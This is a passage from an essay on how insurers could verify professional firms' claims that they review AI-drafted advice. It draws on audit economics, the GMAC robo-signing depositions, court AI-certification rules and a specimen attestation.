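The signers also know different things. A reviewer knows whether they read the memo, but the managing partner may never have watched anyone review one. An insurer could combine the three by asking the managing partner for an annual declaration that includes a test score and is based on the records for each document.

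### How often an insurer has to check

Suppose an insurer audits some firms each year and penalises any that attested to reviews they did not do. A firm that cares only about its average costs does better by reviewing honestly if:

> Chance of an audit × penalty > cost saved by skipping review

The hypothetical firm saves £333,000 a year by skipping review. If the penalty is £2 million, the chance of an audit must be at least one in six to make skipping unprofitable.

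This assumes that the firm knows the chance of an audit and can afford the penalty, and that auditors never mistake rubber-stamping for real review or the reverse. It also assumes that the firm acts as one person. A partner who approves memos without reading them saves his own time, but all the partners share the penalty, so he may keep doing it even when the firm as a whole stands to lose.

| What the firm gains by lying | Penalty | How often an audit recognises rubber-stamping | Minimum chance of an audit |
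|---|---|---|---|
| £333,000 of review time | £2 million | Always | 1 in 6 |
| £333,000 of review time | £2 million | Half the time | 1 in 3 |
| £333,000 of review time | £500,000 | Always | 2 in 3 |
| £32,300 discount | £2 million | Always | About 1 in 62 |
| £32,300 discount | £500,000 | Always | About 1 in 15 |

The rows with the £32,300 discount apply when the attestation is voluntary. A firm that doesn't want to review can then admit it and pay the full premium, so lying saves it only the discount. The insurer therefore needs few audits to make lying unprofitable.

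But this approach can only get firms to answer honestly. Even with a one-in-six chance of an audit, a firm that looked only at its costs would give up a £32,300 discount rather than spend £333,000 on review. Audits can make an attestation believable, but the firm needs another reason to review AI outputs, such as its duty to clients or an insurer that refuses to cover firms that don't.

A £2 million penalty is also hard to arrange. English courts will not enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, so an insurer cannot simply write that figure into the policy. A firm that lies risks an uninsured claim, professional discipline and the loss of clients. Those could easily cost a large firm £2 million, but a small firm may close after losing much less.

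*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a similar problem. In the model, one party knows how large its loss was, and the other can find out only by paying for a check that is always right. If the parties must decide in advance which reports to check, the best contract looks like ordinary insurance with an excess. The policyholder bears small losses without any check, and the insurer checks every claim for a larger one.

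Townsend then showed, with an example, that checking claims at random can leave both parties better off. They save part of the cost of checking, while the threat of a check keeps the policyholder honest. In his example, a policyholder caught lying loses everything. If policyholders feared that outcome enough, the chance of a check could be almost zero, though never zero.

His result supports auditing firms at random, but real audits are harder than the checks in his model. Those checks perfectly reveal the loss a policyholder is hiding, while an auditor has to infer from records and tests how carefully a firm works. Both parties in the model also know the odds of a check, so an insurer would do well to publish how many firms it audits each year.

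### The mortgage affidavits that nobody read

Signatures on individual documents failed on a large scale in the United States. In autumn 2010, reports emerged that companies servicing $6.4 trillion of American mortgages might have skipped legal steps before foreclosing on homes, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010). Employees and contractors testified that they had signed thousands of documents claiming personal knowledge they did not have, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

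One of them was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team that prepared documents at GMAC Mortgage. A lawyer for a homeowner in Maine questioned him under oath in June 2010. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. When he signed an affidavit, he checked the sums owed against GMAC's computer system and looked at a few details such as the borrower's name. He did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached, although the affidavit in that case stated that a true copy of the loan note was attached. A notary then certified his signature without seeing him sign.

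Stephan said that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours. He also signed deeds and mortgage assignments, which may have been quicker, but signing 400 documents in an eight-hour day would have left him an average of only 72 seconds for each. An insurer that knew how many documents he signed would have had good reason to doubt the signatures without opening any files.

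He had three days' training for the role and believed he was following GMAC's procedures. His pay did not depend on how many documents he signed. An oath and a notary's stamp are more formal than anything an insurer is likely to require, yet they made no difference because nobody normally checked.

The false affidavits did not necessarily lead to wrongful foreclosures. Banking regulators reviewed 14 mortgage companies and found pervasive problems with documents but not widespread wrongful foreclosures, according to *Mortgage Foreclosures* (2011), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. An attestation can likewise be false at a firm whose AI drafts are mostly right. The insurer would lose little money that year, but it would have set the firm's premium based on protection that did not exist.

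### What courts ask lawyers to certify

Some American judges now require lawyers to certify how they checked work done with AI. Yeary (2026) collected several of these orders. One New York judge wants a certificate that a human has verified and reviewed the filing. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania asks parties to certify that they checked the accuracy of everything AI generated, including all citations.

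Florida has chosen wording that is easier to test. Since June 15, 2026, anyone filing a document in its courts must certify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", the National Law Review reported. An opponent can look up a cited case but can't easily find out whether a person reviewed the filing. The rule also lets judges impose sanctions, according to Insurance Journal.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of courts with and without these certificates. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the certificates do not work, and cites more than 1,500 American cases of AI-invented material in three years, over 650 of them in 2026. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, also observed that the problem persists despite judges' orders and training courses. These counts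 cannot show whether certificates work, because lawyers' use of AI grew over the same period and courts that had already seen invented cases were probably more likely to adopt a rule.

The National Law Review article makes the better point that American lawyers who file in federal court already certify, under a long-standing procedural rule called Rule 11, that existing law supports their arguments. A further certificate barely changes the penalty for an invented case or the chance of being caught, so it gives a reckless lawyer little new reason to check. Some judges agree. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that one Illinois magistrate judge withdrew his AI order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

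The article proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite, and that court software reject any filing that is missing a copy. That would raise the chance of a check to nearly 100%. A professional firm could do something similar by attaching its sources to each memo. The tax adviser's colleague could not have attached the invented ruling, but a real ruling that did not support the advice would still pass.

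### Why firms might hide their use of AI

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration with any document that contains AI-generated content. The Chief Justice said only "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included one, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If only 1% of those filings had contained AI-generated content, about 280 should have included a declaration.

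*Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reported that the court had received only two declarations by November 2024, even though it had promised in May not to draw negative conclusions from them. Fear of the judges' reaction therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the low number. Many people may not have known about the rule. Those who did also had a reason not to declare, because the Chief Justice expected opponents to examine the citations in a declared document much more closely.

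Firms could respond similarly to an insurer that asks for strict attestations about AI work. They might record fewer documents as AI-assisted, and staff who use unapproved tools would have another reason not to mention them.

Ontario requires lawyers to certify the authorities in every written argument, whether or not they used AI, according to *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026). An insurer could likewise ask how a firm checks all its written advice. The firm would then gain nothing by hiding its use of AI, and the attestation would also cover invented material that a client sends.

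### Legal definitions of meaningful involvement

UK data protection law has a definition that is useful for drafting an attestation because it distinguishes real human involvement from a token gesture. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The law concerns decisions about people, such as refusing somebody a job or a loan, and does not regulate how an adviser checks a tax memo.

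The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a test for human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person should assess the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, have the authority to alter the outcome, and have enough training to understand the system's limits. Designing the system does not count as involvement, and neither do occasional spot checks, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person was involved.

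The ICO found that many employers using automated recruitment tools wrongly believed they met the standard for meaningful human involvement. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who was trained to review every candidate's score. The manager read the answers of candidates marked green but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO would treat the red rejections as solely automated. A single firm-wide statement about oversight would hide this difference, so an attestation should describe separately how the firm handles each class of work.

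Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A tool that drafts tax memos would not normally be high-risk, but an insurer can still use Article 14's definition of oversight, regardless of when the duties take effect.

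Neither definition requires anyone to test how many errors the overseer catches. An attestation can use their criteria for authority, training and timing, but it also needs the result of such a test.

### A specimen

The specimen below would replace "AI output is subject to appropriate human oversight" at the invented tax firm. All the details are imaginary.

| Field | What the firm attests | What would show it to be false |
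|---|---|---|
| Work covered | We sent clients 20,000 pieces of written advice in the year to 30 September 2026. We treat all of them as AI-assisted. | Email or billing records show more |
| Risk tier | High: 1,000 documents about transactions or tax of £100,000 or more. Standard: the other 19,000. | A large transaction appears in the standard tier |
| Reviewer and competence | Twelve chartered tax advisers review high-tier work. Each has five years' experience in the relevant tax, does not review their own drafts and can stop a document. | A partner sent out a document that a reviewer had rejected |
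| Checks performed | High: the reviewer opened every authority in an official source, confirmed that it supports the advice and looked for missing exceptions. Standard: software checked all citations. An adviser read the 1,000 documents it flagged and 900 others chosen at random. Nobody reviewed the remaining 17,100. | The database log contains no search for an authority in a high-tier document |
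| Tools used | Drafting tool and version, with the date of any change. Citation checker from a different supplier. | Invoices or logs show another tool |
| Exceptions | Six high-tier documents went out unreviewed. We checked them later, found one error and told the client. | The firm knew of a seventh |
| Test results | An outside tester planted 20 errors in high-tier drafts without warning. Reviewers caught 11, and wrongly rejected 1 of 20 sound drafts. | The tester's report gives different figures |
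| Records kept | AI drafts, final versions, search logs and reasons for rejections, for seven years. | The firm cannot produce them for a document the auditor picks |
| Signature | The managing partner, after asking all 12 reviewers how they work. | A reviewer was never asked |

The number of documents lets the insurer calculate whether the reviewers had enough time, as it could have done with Stephan. The risk tiers let the firm spend that time where an error would cost the most. The insurer should agree the £100,000 threshold in advance, or the firm could put difficult work in the standard tier.

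The reviewer field covers the reviewer's qualifications and power to stop a document. The attestation describes the checks in the past tense and in enough detail for an auditor to repeat them. The checks include a search for missing exceptions because software is particularly bad at noticing omissions.

An underwriter may be alarmed to read that nobody reviewed 17,100 documents, but a firm that wrote the vague sentence could be leaving just as many unreviewed. Reading the other 2,900 at ten minutes each costs about £48,300, compared with £333,000 for reading everything, so the firm would also save less by lying about the review. With a £2 million penalty, an audit chance of about one in 41 would be enough to make the promised review cheaper than pretending to do it.

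The tools field matters because a test result may no longer apply after the model changes. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes a Pennsylvania magistrate judge who also requires lawyers to name the tools they used.

The exceptions field lets the firm report lapses truthfully. A year with no exceptions would be a little suspicious at a firm this size. The records let someone else check the other answers, and keeping them for seven years allows for claims that arrive long after the advice.

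The test score is the only field that measures how well review works. Catching 11 of 20 errors is a detection rate of 55%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 77%. The observed rate is better than the roughly 40% typical of the experiments with known errors.

The firm should offer the specimen attestation as an account of the past year, not as a condition of cover for the next. If the same details were a condition, a careful firm could lose its cover after one missed search.

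### Having somebody else check it

Accountants can check an attestation under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. An independent practitioner compares the subject with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Most of the specimen's fields provide such criteria, but the phrase "appropriate human oversight" does not. The standard also counts omissions as misstatements, so leaving out a seventh lapse would matter even if every sentence in the attestation were true.

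The standard distinguishes two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk and reports whether they noticed anything that suggests a material misstatement.

For the specimen, limited assurance might involve interviewing reviewers and comparing 30 documents with the search logs. Reasonable assurance might add a blind second review. The standard leaves much of this to the practitioner's judgement, so an insurer should read the description of the practitioner's procedures as well as the conclusion.

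A cheaper option is to hire a tester to carry out agreed steps and report the results without giving an opinion. The IAASB does not class this as assurance, but it may be all an insurer needs. If the tester plants 20 errors and reports that reviewers caught 11, the underwriter can decide how much weight to give that result.

The test will sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose reviewers must catch at least five of the 20 errors to pass. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors will pass 95% of the time, and rubber-stampers who catch 10% will pass 4% of the time. To allow for these mistakes, the insurer in the first example would have to audit about 18% of firms instead of one in six (about 17%). An honest firm would then pay an average of about £19,000 a year in undeserved penalties. If the insurer penalised only firms that failed two separate secret tests, this average would fall below £1,000.

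Audit firm inspections are a model for checks that continue from year to year. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to inspect firms that audit public companies. The Act required annual inspections of firms with more than 100 such clients, and inspections at least every three years for the rest. Inspectors examine selected audits and the firm's procedures. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay private under the Act if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months.

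An insurer could give firms a similar period to correct problems, which would make them less afraid of being tested. The policy would need to include the firm's agreement to inspections, because the insurer has no legal power to inspect. The insurer should also choose the auditor, because an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting the firm.

### Records that help the client's lawyer

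A firm's lawyers may object that detailed records will help clients sue. If a client loses £400,000 over an invented ruling, the client's lawyer could use those records to show the court that the firm knew its reviewers had missed nine of 20 planted errors.

At Stephan's deposition, the homeowner's lawyer asked whether he kept a log of what he signed. GMAC's lawyers raised a related objection, arguing that any log would be protected as preparation for litigation. Stephan then answered that he had none. Having no log did not protect GMAC, because his testimony about his routine was damaging enough.

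Records also help a careful firm. The colleague who missed the invented ruling in the tax memo could use the search log to show that he had looked up most of the other authorities.

The objection is stronger for test scores. In England, legal privilege would not normally protect routine tests, because firms don't run them to get legal advice or mainly for litigation. In the United States, Sarbanes-Oxley keeps audit firms' inspection documents out of civil lawsuits, but an insurer and a firm cannot create that protection by contract. They can reduce the risk by having a confidential auditor keep the detailed results and report only totals, though a court might still order the auditor to hand over the details. Some firms will reasonably decide that the discount is not worth the remaining risk.

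### Small firms and the cost of testing

A test with 20 planted errors costs £4,000 at a firm of any size. That is 20p per document for a firm that produces 20,000 documents, but £8 for a sole practitioner who produces 500. If the sole practitioner's work carries the same risk per document as the larger firm's, careful review should reduce the premium by only about £810, about a fifth of what the test costs.

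Small firms could share the cost of testing their review. Suppose 40 sole practitioners join a scheme and each pay £200, the cost of planting one error in their work. The scheme can estimate the group's average detection rate to within about 15 percentage points, but it can't identify a careless member, who would share the group's good score.

The scheme could instead choose four practices at random each year and give each the full test. This would cost each member an average of £400, or about half the discount. If a practice has a one-in-ten chance of being tested and the test always detects rubber-stamping, a penalty of just over £8,100 would remove the gain from falsely claiming the discount. A small practice could realistically pay that, unlike £2 million. A lawyers' mutual or a professional body could run the scheme.

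A sole practitioner also has nobody else to review the work, so the specimen's ban on reviewing one's own drafts would exclude them. Yet a sole practitioner who checks every source in an AI draft may review it very well. An insurer could accept that as review and use the test to check whether it works.

### Watching the reviewers

Search logs and secret tests also let employers watch their staff closely. Reviewers may resent this and may start working to make the log look good. Data protection law also limits how much information an employer may collect about its staff. The insurer does not need to know how long a named person spent on each page, so the firm could record only which sources a reviewer opened and what they changed.

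Firms should tell reviewers that they will be tested, but not when. They could also give the insurer only the combined score and let one quality manager see individual results. The manager needs the names because a good average could hide a partner who sometimes approves work without reading it, although one missed error is weak evidence against any reviewer.

### Tolerating lapses and punishing concealment

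An attestation that allows no lapses gives firms a reason to hide them. Macintosh Zheng argues that people who are honest about using AI should not fare worse than those who say nothing. He points to a British Columbia tribunal that tells parties to correct the record as soon as they discover an error, and notes that almost no other policy covers what to do in that situation.

Isolated lapses cost an insurer little. In the premium model, rubber-stamping one of the 1,000 high-value documents adds about £16 to the correct premium. Ten lapses add about £160, which is too little to be worth disputing.

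A fixed allowance of ten lapses would give the firm a reason to conceal the eleventh. The insurer could avoid this by charging £16 for every lapse the firm reports and keeping the large penalty for lapses the firm knew about but did not report. The firm would then save £16 by hiding a lapse but risk losing far more.

The insurer would still have to treat frequent missed reviews differently from occasional ones. A firm that reported 400 unread documents out of 1,000 would owe about £6,400 more in premium, but it would also have shown that its review system does not work. The underwriter could reasonably withdraw the discount or require changes before renewal, without accusing the firm of lying.
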